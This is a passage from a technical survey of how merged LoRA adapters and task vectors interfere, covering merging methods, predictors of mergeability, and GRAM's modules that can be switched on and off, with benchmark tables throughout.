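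The cross terms also depend on how each adapter's scale is divided between B and A, which is arbitrary. Multiplying B₁ by 10 and dividing A₁ by 10 leaves the product B₁A₁ unchanged, so the adapter behaves exactly as before on its own. But in the average, B₁A₂ becomes ten times as large and B₂A₁ a tenth as large, so testing the adapters separately cannot predict the result.

Developers can avoid this by adding the products BA. Zhang, You and colleagues (2025) add them in *LoRI* by placing the factors side by side, so that each B is multiplied only by its own A. When they merged four ordinary LoRA adapters on Llama-3-8B, adding the products gave a score of 57.8% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 54.1% for combining the factors separately.

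### Methods for reducing conflict

Scaled task arithmetic is plain merging at a strength λ below 1. It assumes that the damage comes from the size of the combined update, and that scaling the update down reduces the damage faster than the benefit. The products between layers do shrink faster than the benefit.

A single λ, however, treats every direction in the weights alike, even though a change in one direction may do little harm to one task and ruin another. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (Zangooei, Robati Shirzad et al., 2026) compares averaging two fine-tuned models with training one model on both data sets. It approximates each task's loss, the error that training minimises, by a quadratic curve. Under this approximation, averaging matches joint training if the two losses curve as sharply as each other in every direction. Suppose instead that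 in one direction the first task's loss curves nine times as sharply as the second's. Joint training with equal weights then moves a tenth of the way from the first task's best setting to the second's, while averaging moves halfway. The first task's extra loss grows with the square of the distance from its best setting, so averaging, which moves five times as far, makes that extra loss 25 times as large.

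TIES detects conflict in individual weights. It first trims the small entries in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then adds up the remaining entries, takes the sign of their sum, and averages only the entries with that sign. If four modules change a weight by +0.5, +0.3, −0.6 and +0.02, trimming removes the 0.02. The others sum to +0.2, so the merged change is the average of the two positive entries, +0.4. TIES drops the −0.6, although it was the largest of the four changes.

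DARE drops each entry of a task vector at random with probability p and divides the remaining entries by 1 − p. It is based on the assumption that most of a module's changes are redundant, so sparser task vectors will work as well and overlap less often. If DARE keeps half the entries, two modules both change a given weight a quarter of the time. But the rescaling preserves each entry's average value, so the disturbance B₂A₂h also stays the same on average. The rescaling makes the remaining overlaps larger, and the random dropping adds noise.

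Methods based on singular vectors split each update into rank-one pieces,

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,

where the numbers σ, the singular values, give the strength of each piece in descending order. Here the subscripts count pieces of one update, not modules. The u vectors are orthogonal to one another, and so are the v vectors. Keeping only the strongest pieces assumes that they contain the skill and that the weak ones mostly get in other modules' way. According to Su, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Tensorized Clustered LoRA Merging for Multi-Task Interference*, one such method retains 99% of accuracy with a tenth of the adapter's size.

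None of these three methods would have fixed the example in which module 2 cancelled half of module 1's effect. The two updates change different entries of the matrix, so TIES finds no conflicting signs. DARE leaves the expected output unchanged. Each update has rank one, so the remaining method has no weaker pieces to discard.

Su and colleagues compared the methods on ten tasks that the adapters had not seen in training. On Phi-3, the average score was 67.2% for plain averaging, 66.9% for TIES and 67.7% for singular vectors. On Mistral-7B, the scores were 61.9%, 62.9% and 62.7%. The averages rose to 68.9% on Phi-3 and 64.9% on Mistral-7B when the researchers sorted the training examples into ten groups of similar texts and trained one adapter per group before merging. Splitting all the adapters jointly into shared pieces then added only 0.2 and 0.1 points.

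Chen and Tan (2026), in *HiP-LoRA*, apply the same decomposition to the base matrix W instead. They argue that adapters do the most harm when they change W's strongest directions, on which many abilities depend. Their training method penalises changes along the 32 strongest directions and keeps the rest of the update orthogonal to them.

They merged four adapters by plain addition on Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary adapters fell from 92.3% to 32.2% on ScienceQA, a set of science questions, and from 55.6% to 25.1% on GSM8K. With the new method, the scores fell from 94.1% to 79.1% and from 57.4% to 49.6%. Keeping ordinary adapters out of the strongest directions was enough to roughly halve the losses, which supports the explanation. The results of a direct check were less clear. Deleting a stronger direction from the base model did more damage, with a correlation of 0.86, but the 95% interval ran from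 0.14 to 0.95. Adding a little noise along a direction, which is closer to what an adapter does, gave a correlation of only 0.14, which is compatible with zero.

### How much of the damage is interaction

In *Audit Before You Merge*, Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026) merged four public LoRA adapters, one each for mathematics, code, general language tasks and medicine, into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested the merged model on GSM8K, HumanEval (programming) and MATH-500 (harder mathematics).

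| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapters | 0.707 | 0.628 | 0.154 |
| Plain addition | 0.603 | 0.445 | 0.142 |
| Scaled by 0.5 | 0.705 | 0.561 | 0.170 |
| TIES | 0.712 | 0.543 | 0.172 |
| DARE | 0.622 | 0.457 | 0.144 |
| MagMax (keeps the largest change to each weight) | 0.685 | 0.524 | 0.168 |

DARE scores close to plain addition, as would be expected because it leaves the average update unchanged. TIES does about as well as scaling, and part of its benefit may come from scaling, because it also shrinks the combined update. Aharon and colleagues also projected each new update to be orthogonal to the earlier ones, which raised the GSM8K score by 2 points but did not improve the HumanEval score.

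The adapters' separate effects account for almost all of the GSM8K loss. Alone, the mathematics adapter lowers the score by 4.7 points, the general one by 5.3 and the code one by 2.2, while the medical one raises it by 1.6. Adding these effects predicts a loss of 10.6 points, and the measured loss was 10.5 in the main run and 9.2 in a later one. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so an interaction of a few points could still exist. Even so, an evaluator who had tested each adapter on GSM8K would have predicted most of the loss.

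On Mistral-7B, the base model scored 49.8%, a mathematics adapter raised this to 52.7%, and a general adapter lowered it to 36.5%. Adding both changes to the base score predicts 39.4%, which was too low. The merged model scored 44.7%, a positive interaction of 5.3 points.

Scaling by 0.5 reversed more than half of the drop in Llama's GSM8K score. If the effects were proportional to strength, the score would have recovered to about 0.655, but it reached 0.705. However, none of the four adapters had clearly improved GSM8K, and the code adapter lowered the HumanEval score from 0.628 to 0.598. A merge can therefore score well on these tests by staying close to the base model. The results show that scaling limits harm, but they give little evidence that it preserves skills the adapters added.

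Aharon and colleagues had originally collected two defective adapters in place of the code and medical ones. Merging that original set lowered the GSM8K score by 21.7 points, compared with 9.2 points for the four sound adapters in the same series of runs. Adding one of the defective adapters to the sound four barely changed the score, from 0.615 to 0.612. Adding the other, which its developer had trained on Llama-3 instead of Llama-3.1, lowered the score to 0.381, so that adapter alone explains the larger drop. Its weight changes were also nearly three times as large as those of the largest sound adapter, and none of the runs separates the effect of size from that of the wrong base model.

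A quick behavioural check on ten short prompts did not reveal a problem with this adapter, which changed the next-token probabilities less than the sound mathematics adapter did. Its public page listed it for Llama-3.1, but its configuration file named the wrong base model. In a random sample of 80 public adapters found by searching for two base models, only six matched the intended version and had more than a trivial effect. Many of the rest would work on a different version.

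### Merging four strong adapters

The adapters in *LoRI* gave much larger gains, so merging them could reduce performance more. Zhang and colleagues trained them for language understanding, mathematics, code and safety. Their method, LoRI, sets each adapter's matrix A to random values and trains only matrix B. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the adapters are too. LoRI-D trains all of B's entries, and LoRI-S trains only a tenth of them.

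These are the results on Llama-3-8B, in per cent. Refusals are the share of harmful requests that the model refuses, and "magnitude" means removing small entries before merging.

| Adapters and method | Language understanding | GSM8K | HumanEval | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, each alone | 87.1 | 64.4 | 34.7 | 91.6 |
| LoRA, sum of products | 85.0 | 57.8 | 13.0 | 84.4 |
| LoRA, factors combined | 84.8 | 54.1 | 14.2 | 79.4 |
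| LoRA, magnitude | 81.9 | 50.3 | 24.1 | 74.4 |
| LoRA, TIES | 72.6 | 24.0 | 32.5 | 77.8 |
| LoRA, DARE | 79.1 | 48.9 | 34.1 | 74.1 |
| LoRI-D, each alone | 87.3 | 63.2 | 43.2 | 92.8 |
| LoRI-D, sum of products | 83.2 | 55.8 | 40.5 | 86.6 |
| LoRI-D, factors combined | 82.5 | 53.8 | 40.9 | 85.9 |
| LoRI-S, sum of products | 81.2 | 45.2 | 34.3 | 84.7 |
| LoRI-S, factors combined | 79.1 | 41.3 | 23.2 | 78.8 |

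The same experiment on Mistral-7B gave:

| Adapters and method | Language understanding | GSM8K | HumanEval | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, each alone | 86.9 | 57.8 | 33.8 | 91.9 |
| LoRA, sum of products | 82.5 | 52.4 | 32.3 | 75.6 |
| LoRA, factors combined | 81.4 | 48.0 | 33.1 | 76.6 |
| LoRA, magnitude | 77.5 | 42.7 | 32.7 | 80.9 |
| LoRA, TIES | 31.3 | 23.5 | 32.0 | 81.9 |
| LoRA, DARE | 76.1 | 43.0 | 32.0 | 83.4 |
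| LoRI-D, each alone | 87.1 | 58.0 | 33.8 | 94.7 |
| LoRI-D, sum of products | 79.3 | 52.4 | 34.4 | 83.8 |
| LoRI-D, factors combined | 78.1 | 50.5 | 35.2 | 79.7 |
| LoRI-S, sum of products | 79.2 | 46.1 | 33.3 | 79.4 |
| LoRI-S, factors combined | 75.5 | 40.3 | 28.8 | 83.1 |

Merging affects performance on the same four tasks differently on the two base models. Adding ordinary adapters lowered code performance by 21.7 points with Llama but only 1.5 with Mistral, where refusals fell by 16.3 points instead. These merges used a strength of 0.4, so scaling did not prevent the damage. A developer who has merged a set of skills safely on one base model cannot assume the same set will work on another.

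TIES did far worse here than in the tests by Aharon and colleagues. One likely reason is that Zhang and colleagues applied the pruning methods to the A and B matrices separately, not to the finished updates. The comparison therefore doesn't show how TIES performs on whole task vectors.

LoRI's clearest advantage was on code problems with Llama, where it scored 40.5% against 13.0% for ordinary adapters. With both base models, it did worse on language understanding than plain addition of ordinary adapters. Near-orthogonality cannot fully explain LoRI's successes, because a random matrix A responds about equally strongly to inputs of the same length from any task. An adapter therefore remains active on the other tasks' inputs.

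For safety, the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse matters more than the refusal rate. With LoRI-D, that share rose from 7.2% with the safety adapter alone to 13.4% after the merge on Llama, and from 5.3% to 16.2% on Mistral. Zhang and colleagues consider merging insufficient where safety requirements are strict. They recommend training the safety adapter first and then training each skill on top of it, although this means that finished modules can no longer be combined freely.

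### A skill damaged by two other modules

An earlier study had already found that a module's skill can suffer from two others. Morrison, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Merge to Learn*, fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2 7B separately for scientific literature, safety and coding, and added the task vectors to a general assistant model. With all three, the assistant kept most of its gains in safety and coding, but its science score was lower than before they had added anything. To find the cause, they merged the vectors in pairs. Their results cover all eight configurations, so each combination can be compared with its additive prediction:

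| Vectors added | Science score | Additive prediction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | |
| Science | 34.8 | |
| Safety | 25.6 | |
| Coding | 24.9 | |
| Science and safety | 31.6 | 32.6 |
| Science and coding | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| Safety and coding | 18.8 | 22.7 |
| All three | 26.6 | 29.7 |

Science combines almost additively with either safety or coding. Safety and coding together depart most from the additive prediction, scoring 3.9 points below it. The score falls by 8.2 points, from 34.8 with science alone to 26.6 with all three. Morrison and colleagues concluded that interference between the safety and coding vectors most likely caused this loss, but the separate effects of the two already account for 5.1 points, so interference explains only part of it. The study gives no error margins for these scores, so the smaller departures may be noise.

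This can happen without the science vector, because safety and coding together also lower the general assistant's score. One possible mechanism is that the coding vector changes an early layer's output on a scientific text, and the safety vector's update in a later layer acts on that change. This is the product Δ₂Δ₁x, with x now coming from a third task. The two vectors may also push a unit past a threshold that neither reaches alone, or each may remove part of the margin by which the model answered correctly. Morrison and colleagues did not test which of these occurred.

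The average also hides large differences between the nine science tasks. With all three vectors, the score on DiSCoMaT fell from the general assistant's 22.8 to 14.4, while the score on BioRED rose from 33.2 to 49.3. Better merging rules did not solve the problem. The science score was 28.0 with TIES and 24.7 with DARE.

Testing each pair only on its own two skills would have missed the problem. Science performance looks good when the science module is paired with either safety or coding, and the safety and coding pair does well on its own two skills. The warning sign appears only when that pair is tested on science. For twenty modules with one test each, running every pair on its own two tests takes 380 runs, while running every pair on all twenty tests takes 3,800.

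## Predicting interference before modules are combined

Running every test on every pair of twenty modules takes thousands of runs, and larger sets take far more. Evaluators could skip most of these runs if a measurement taken before merging predicted the merged model's performance. The measurement could describe one module, such as the size of its weight changes, or a pair, such as the angle between their updates. The right kind depends on whether a module merges well in general or only with certain others, and recent studies disagree about this.

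### Mergeability as an average over partners

Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Will it Merge?*, defined a module's mergeability as its average performance after merging with random partners. For a task vector τ and base weights θ, it is

S(τ) = average over P of f(θ + merge(τ, P)).

Here P is a random set of partner modules, merge(τ, P) is the single update that a merging method makes from τ and its partners, and f is the merged model's score on τ's own task.

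In the main experiment, each module corrected a single mistake. The researchers tested Llama-3.2-3B on 1,931 questions, each with eight possible answers, from PopQA, a set of factual questions about people, places and works. The model answered 1,107 correctly. For each of the other 824, they trained a LoRA adapter on the Wikipedia page about the question's subject, and 639 of these adapters corrected the answer. They then merged each of the 639 with 50 random others, repeated this five or ten times, and checked whether the correction survived. An adapter's S is the share of merges in which its correction survived.

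Some adapters merge better than others. If all adapters were equally robust, their scores would differ only by luck, like the number of heads in repeated coin tosses. At a success rate of 50%, for example, only about one adapter in a thousand would survive all ten merges. The actual scores did not fit this pattern.

The best explanation for differences in S was how close the base model already was to the correct answer. The researchers measured this as the probability the base model gave its most likely answer minus the probability it gave the correct one. This gap was generally smaller for adapters with a higher S. The size of the weight update had a correlation of only 0.10 with S.

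A second experiment used Lots-of-LoRAs, a public collection of adapters for many language tasks. The researchers selected 81 adapters that each reached at least 99% accuracy alone, and merged each with ten others at a time. Again, S was higher for tasks that the base model already did well.

This second result follows partly from the definition. Suppose the base model scores 90% on a task, an adapter raises this to 99%, and merging removes the adapter's entire gain. The merged model still scores 90%, so S is 0.90. Another adapter that raises a score from 10% to 99% and keeps three quarters of its gain after merging gets an S of only 0.77.

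This objection does not apply to the PopQA result, because the base model had answered all 639 questions wrongly. When the base model is wrong, a small gap means that a small change is enough to correct the answer. The adapters with high scores had also raised the correct answer's probability by more. Both facts suggest that these adapters left a wider margin, so merging could remove more of their effect before the answer became wrong again.

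To test whether partners matter, Rahamim and colleagues took adapters with an S of 1 and merged them with partners from groups with low, middling and high scores. The adapters' accuracy hardly changed, and they concluded that mergeability is mainly a property of the module itself. But these adapters' corrections had already survived merging with every random set of partners, so the test covered only modules selected for being insensitive to partners. An adapter with an S of 0.6 is more informative, because its correction survived only six of ten merges that differed only in the partners.

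### Dependence on the partner and the method

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the claim that mergeability is a property of the module itself in *Demystifying Mergeability*. They fine-tuned two versions of the image model CLIP on 20 classification tasks and merged all 190 pairs with five methods. For each pair, they divided the merged model's accuracy on each task by the accuracy of the model trained for that task, then averaged the two ratios.

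They also took 28 measurements of each pair before merging, and looked for the weighted sum of these that correlated best with the accuracy kept after merging. To test the sum on unfamiliar tasks, they took each task in turn, set aside the 19 pairs that included it, fitted the weights on the other 171, and predicted the accuracy kept for the 19.

| Merging method | Correlation, ViT-B/16 | Correlation, ViT-B/32 | Average accuracy kept, ViT-B/16 |
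|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | 0.45 | 0.62 | 91% |
| Plain averaging | 0.59 | 0.70 | 96% |
| Task singular vectors | 0.63 | 0.69 | 98% |
| TIES | 0.46 | 0.54 | 84% |
| DARE | 0.60 | 0.68 | 96% |

The most useful measurements compared the two models' gradients, which describe how each model's error would respond to small changes in its weights or inputs. Pairs with similar gradients merged better under all five methods. Leaving out the gradient measurements lowered the average correlation by 0.15 on one model and 0.13 on the other.

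Other measurements predicted accuracy under one merging method but not another. One measure of how similarly two models respond to the same images correlated at 0.57 with the accuracy kept under task singular vectors, but at −0.08 under TIES. The same degree of similarity can have different effects depending on the method. Averaging two identical modules gives back the same module, while adding them at full strength doubles the update, which may overshoot.

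The results of Rahamim and colleagues also depend somewhat on the merging method. The link they found between S and the base model's knowledge held under two merging methods but disappeared under plain averaging, possibly because very few adapters then had scores between 0 and 1.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, argue that the choice of merging method hardly matters. They merged models fine-tuned on eight language tasks and found that performance losses differed significantly between tasks (p ≈ 10⁻³⁶) but not between five merging methods (p = 0.58). However, their test of the methods treats the large differences between tasks as noise, which can hide a real difference between methods. On Llama-3.2-3B, the average loss was 17% with plain averaging and 57% with DARE. Some tasks did lose performance under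 every method. On Qwen2.5-3B, merging removed between 31% and 48% of the accuracy on WNLI, a test of what pronouns refer to. Since the WNLI model was merged with the same seven models each time, the results don't show whether it would also do badly with others.

The results of Zhou and colleagues don't rule out that interference depends largely on the individual modules. The distance between two gradients is large whenever one of them is very large, so a large distance can come from one module alone. A more direct test would give each module its own score, predict each pair's interference from the sum of its two scores, and measure how much variation remained.

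### Harm that runs mostly one way

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, reject the idea of a single score per module and add that interference has a direction. Module A can harm module B more than B harms A. They measure this by retention, the share of a module's gain over the base model that survives the merge:

retention of A with B = (merged score − base score) / (score with A alone − base score),

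with all scores taken on A's task. A retention of 1 means that A keeps its whole gain, and 0 means that the model is back at the base score. B's retention with A is a separate number.

They report that safety modules are usually the ones harmed. They argue this happens because refusing harmful requests depends on a few sensitive directions in the weights, which other modules can easily overwrite. But their figures come from a simulator, with small pilot runs, and the simulator generates artificial updates with conflicts built in. The figures illustrate what would happen if real modules behaved as the researchers assume.

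Real merges harm some modules much more than others. When Cao and colleagues averaged eight Qwen2.5-3B models, a sentence-sentiment task lost 1.8% of its accuracy and WNLI lost 48.1%. Because all eight models were merged at once, we can't tell which of the other models caused the damage to a given module.

### Whether the definitions explain the disagreement

Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Suppose a coding module and a safety module produce these scores on their own tests:

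| | Coding | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 40 |
| Module alone | 60 | 90 |
| Both merged | 58 | 60 |
| Score used by Rahamim and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Share of accuracy kept, used by Zhou and colleagues | 0.97 | 0.67 |
| Retention, used by Tang and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.40 |

The two modules score about equally on the first measure, although the safety module has lost more than half its gain. Zhou and colleagues would average the two shares and record 0.82 for the pair. That average doesn't show which module was harmed more.

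A module's average score is also a better guide to how it will do in a large set than in a pair. A module with an average score of 0.7 may score 0.7 with every partner, or 1.0 with half of them and 0.4 with the rest. That difference has its full effect in a pair but mostly averages out in a random set of 50. If partners vary independently, the average effect of 50 of them varies about a seventh as much as the effect of one (1/√50 ≈ 0.14). Rahamim and colleagues found that adapters with higher scores did not consistently do better in small merges, and that the expected order appeared only as the sets grew.

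Both findings can therefore be true. A module's own margin may largely determine whether its skill survives in a large random set, while the partner has more influence in a pair. Evaluators usually have to judge a few modules chosen for a purpose, so they cannot rely on an average over random partners.

### Why angles between updates predict poorly

One shortcut for predicting interference is to compare the directions of two updates, on the assumption that updates at right angles will not interfere. Sivaramakrishnan, Kombaiah Seetha and colleagues (2026), in *PermDoRA*, tested a version of this idea with adapters for different topics in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They merged the adapters both by plain averaging and by a method that averages the updates' directions separately from their lengths. If overlapping directions were the main cause of interference, the second method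 should have done better.

For pairs of adapters on Llama-3.1-8B, both methods scored 0.53%, and on Mistral-7B they scored 1.24% and 1.23%. The researchers concluded that angles are weak predictors of how well adapters combine.

These scores are too low to support much of a conclusion. On three of the topics, the Llama model scored between 0.5% and 0.8% without any topic adapter, so the merged models showed no sign of the adapters' knowledge. Since neither method preserved that knowledge, there was almost no difference between them to predict. The researchers also suggest that the methods agreed because the updates were nearly parallel, but the average cosine of 0.15 corresponds to an angle of about 81 degrees, which is close to perpendicular.

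Better evidence supports the same conclusion. Zhou and colleagues found that, across the 190 pairs of image models, the cosine between task vectors had a correlation of at most 0.08 with the accuracy kept, whichever method they used. Cao and colleagues merged all 28 pairs of their eight Qwen2.5-3B models and found that neither the cosine nor the share of weights with opposite signs was significantly related to the loss.

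This fits the earlier examples, in which orthogonal updates still interfered on some inputs. A single cosine similarity over all the weights can also be low even when the updates overlap strongly in one layer.

Comparing the models' internal values on real inputs predicts interference better. Cao and colleagues ran each pair on the same 40 examples and measured the distance between their hidden states, the internal values in the last layer. Pairs that were further apart lost more accuracy when merged, with p-values of 0.001 to 0.006 for four of the five merging methods. With 28 pairs, those p-values correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6. The WNLI model was in seven of the pairs and was usually the most distant, so this one task may account for much of the result.

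They also offer a geometric explanation. If two models' hidden states are a distance Δ apart, no merged model can be closer than Δ/2 to both. But a merged model only has to match each model on its own task, not both on every input, so two weight-disentangled modules could be far apart by this measure and still merge perfectly.

### Choosing modules and certifying configurations

The square of a correlation gives the share of the variance that a linear prediction explains. At a correlation of 0.7, the best result in the image experiments, the prediction explains 49% of the variance and leaves 51% unexplained. The typical error is therefore √0.51, or 71%, of what it would be if the evaluator guessed the average every time. At a correlation of 0.45, about 80% of the variance remains unexplained and the typical error shrinks by only 11%.

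Even this assumes that an evaluator can convert the predictor's output into an accuracy. Zhou and colleagues built their predictor to rank pairs, and when they trained it to predict accuracy directly, the average correlation fell to about 0.15.

A ranking helps in choosing what to merge. If the scores follow a bell curve, a predictor with a correlation of 0.7 picks the better of two random pairs about 75% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The eight comparisons that Zhu and colleagues predicted before training their modules were also rankings of this kind.

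In *SimMerge*, Bolton, Aakanksha and colleagues (2026) trained such a predictor on 240 merges of language models with 7 billion weights, each combining a specialist in the tested subject with a model trained for something else. For each new pair, the predictor chose one of three merging methods. On average, the merged models closed 65.0% of the gap between the other model's score and the specialist's, compared with 41.8% for the best single method. In merges of three models, the predictor also chose the merging order, and on code this order closed 47 points more of the gap than a random one. The merged pairs still scored 14.5% below the specialists on average.

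Cao and colleagues used hidden-state distances to improve a group of eight adapters in which one task had lost 70.8% of its performance. They replaced that task's adapter with one their measure rated as more compatible, and the worst loss in the group fell to 17.8%.

A wrong prediction does little harm in such cases, because the developer can test the merged model and try another if it fails. Certifying a configuration means approving it without that test, so nobody would notice the mistake until people used the model.

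Suppose merged pairs keep 85% of their accuracy on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and an evaluator wants to approve only pairs that keep at least 85%, which half of all pairs do. If predicted and actual values have a correlation of 0.7 and the errors are normally distributed, the prediction error has a standard deviation of 3.6 points. To keep the risk of a wrong approval to at most 5% for each approved pair, the evaluator can approve only pairs with a predicted value of at least 90.9%, and fewer than 5% of pairs reach that. With a risk limit of 1%, fewer than 1% of pairs would qualify.

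Real errors don't always follow a bell curve. Cao and colleagues gave each adapter a difficulty score that rises as its hidden states become less similar to its partners'. In one group of eight, two adapters with scores of 1.62 and 1.94 lost between 30% and 58% of their performance, depending on the method. Three others with scores from 2.19 to 2.78 lost less than 17%. Any cut-off strict enough to reject the two damaged adapters would also have rejected these three.

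Tang and colleagues propose subtracting from each prediction a safety margin based on the predictor's errors on earlier merges. This can limit the average rate of wrong approvals if new configurations resemble the earlier ones. The limit may not hold for a new kind of module or when users pick unusual combinations. Extending predictions from pairs to larger sets adds another source of error.

Song and Zheng recommend comparing the models' internal representations before merging, treating conflicts in the weights as a secondary sign, and matching the predictor to the merging method. They still advise testing the merged model on tasks that need several skills at once. Those tests also matter because all of these predictors estimate how much of a known skill survives a merge, so even a perfect one would not reveal whether the merged model had gained a dangerous skill that none of its modules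 has alone.

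## Modules trained to be switched on and off

A developer who controls a model's pretraining can train the modules inside the model from the start, so that each works whether the others are on or off. This avoids having to combine finished modules that may not fit together. GRAM, designed by Roland and colleagues, does this with a core block and a removable block for each sensitive subject. The researchers also tested it with all the modules on, a configuration that never occurred in training.

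### How GRAM trains its modules

A language model alternates between attention layers and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers. An MLP layer processes each token by itself. It multiplies its input by one matrix, passes each of the resulting numbers, called hidden units, through a non-linear function, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. GRAM's core block and its modules are all MLPs. In the model with 800 million weights, the core MLP has 6,400 hidden units per layer and each module has 640.

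There is no router. Developers label the training text by subject, and the label decides which blocks run and which weights learn. These are the rules for virology and for general text in the 800-million model:

| Text in the batch | Blocks that run | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | Core and virology module | Virology module every time, core weights half the time |
| General, 80% of general batches | Core | Core weights |
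| General, 20% of general batches | Core and one random module | Core weights and that module |

A batch is the text the model learns from in one training step. The core weights include everything outside the modules, such as attention. The other sensitive subjects follow the same rule as virology.

Letting the core learn from half of the virology batches is a compromise. If it learned from all of them, it would pick up much of the subject, and deleting the module would remove little knowledge of virology. But without any of them, it would miss anything in those papers that would help it with other text.

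The researchers also switch modules on at random, because a module that had only ever run on virology papers might disturb the model's handling of ordinary text whenever it was on. Sensitive text is so scarce that most of a module's training comes from this random activation. Each subject makes up about 0.25% of the data, and the researchers sample it at three or four times that rate, so it fills up to 1% of the batches. Random activation switches each module on in nearly 5% of all batches, so a module trains on roughly five or six times as much general text as text on its own subject.

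No step in this training ever switches on two modules together.

### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues measure performance by loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to each next token in a held-out text, averaged over the text. A lower loss is better. A model improves quickly at the start of training and slowly at the end, so the same difference in loss can represent a little training or a lot. The researchers therefore convert loss into training time.

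They train an ordinary baseline model of the same size on all the data and record its loss about 100 times during training. A model's compute ratio on a subject is the fraction of the baseline's training run at which the baseline had the same loss on that subject. Suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. If a model with its virology module off predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 10,000, its compute ratio on virology is 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the model matches the finished baseline.

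To read off the step for any loss, the researchers fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α),

where s is the step and A, s₀ and α are constants for each subject. The curve has no lower limit, so a model that beats the finished baseline gets a ratio above 1.

Small differences in loss produce large differences in the ratio. With s₀ = 0, α = 0.1 and a final baseline loss of 2.50, a loss of 2.68 (7% higher) gives a ratio of 0.50, and a loss of 2.525 (1% higher) gives 0.905.

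In small models trained on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied the chance that the core learned from a module's topic. Raising that chance from 0 to 1 improved performance on the topic with the module on, where the ratio rose from 0.88 to 1.04. But it made removal worse, because the ratio with the module off also rose, from 0.69 to 0.89.

### Switching on one module at a time

The main experiment used 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's specialised code.

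The researchers compared GRAM with three alternatives. Data filtering trains five models, one on general text alone and four on general text plus one subject each. The LoRA version trains a model on general text, freezes it, then trains an adapter the same size as a GRAM module for each subject. MaxEnt starts with a model trained on everything and trains it to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted subjects. The values below, from the project page by Roland and colleagues, are compute ratios averaged over the configurations with no module or one module on.

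| Method | General text | Subject on | Subjects off | Subjects off, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.530 | 0.578 |
| GRAM | 0.959 | 0.965 | 0.543 | 0.630 |
| LoRA | 0.947 | 0.979 | 0.514 | 0.560 |
| MaxEnt | 0.887 | 1.006 | 0.459 | 0.906 |

The last column shows the results of a simulated attempt to restore a removed subject by fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of it. This fine-tuning mostly reverses MaxEnt's removal, while GRAM and LoRA resist it nearly as well as models that never saw the data.

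The averages don't show how much the ratio varies between subjects. With only the virology module on, GRAM has a ratio of 0.07 on Lisp, 0.65 on nuclear physics and 0.76 on cybersecurity. With its cybersecurity module off, the model thus predicts cybersecurity papers as well as the baseline did three quarters of the way through training, presumably because it learns much of what those papers contain from general text. An evaluator shouldn't assume that switching off a module removes all capability in its subject, and a combination of other modules may draw on what the core has learned about that subject.

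The researchers then trained models with 50 million to 5 billion weights and tested each with only virology on. On the other three subjects, GRAM's average ratio fell from 0.704 in the smallest model to 0.420 in the largest, and filtering's fell from 0.665 to 0.419. Each ratio compares a model with a baseline of its own size, and in absolute terms the larger models are still better at the three removed subjects.

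Resistance to fine-tuning also improved with model size. GRAM's ratio after fine-tuning fell from 1.089 to 0.448. Part of this improvement comes from the test's design, because the fine-tuning sample stayed the same size while the training data grew. The sample equalled about a fifth of a subject's training text for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest.

One outlier in these tests is GRAM's ratio on virology with the module on, which jumped to 1.506 at 5 billion weights. At that size, the researchers had changed how they accumulated gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights) without reducing the extra sampling of sensitive text to match, and they do not treat the jump as a real advantage. The results at each of the two largest sizes also come from a single training run.

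When modules are combined, it matters whether each one changes anything outside its own subject. The project page gives enough detail to check this for the children's stories, where the model had four removable topics. Switching on one module changed the ratio on any other topic by at most 0.014, and on general stories by at most 0.006. This is close to the ideal of weight disentanglement, in which each module affects only its own inputs. If the four separate effects add up, the ratio on general stories would be 0.926 with every module on, compared with 0.940 with none. Roland and colleagues do not report that configuration for the stories, so the prediction is untested. In the version with up to twenty topics, they also kept the number of active weights constant, and the additional modules stayed dormant.

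### All four modules at once

The researchers did switch on all four modules in the 800-million model. These are the compute ratios, averaged over three training runs:

| Text | GRAM, virology only | GRAM, all on | LoRA, virology only | LoRA, all on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.960 | 0.902 | 0.948 | 0.761 |
| Virology | 0.985 | 0.948 | 0.951 | 0.780 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.760 | 0.949 | 0.723 | 0.790 |
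| Nuclear physics | 0.650 | 0.963 | 0.601 | 0.829 |
| Lisp | 0.070 | 0.843 | 0.103 | 0.844 |

With GRAM, virology performance falls by 0.037, from 0.985 ± 0.027 to 0.948 ± 0.028, and the 90% intervals overlap. With LoRA, it falls by 0.171, far outside the error margins. Roland and colleagues conclude that GRAM's capabilities "combine cleanly" and that summing LoRA adapters worsens performance in every category.

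The last three rows rise for both methods because the modules for those subjects are now on. Measuring interference in those rows requires the score of each module alone, but the published values give these scores only as an average. Across the four subjects, GRAM's average falls from 0.965 with one module on to 0.926 with all of them on, while LoRA's falls from 0.979 to 0.811.

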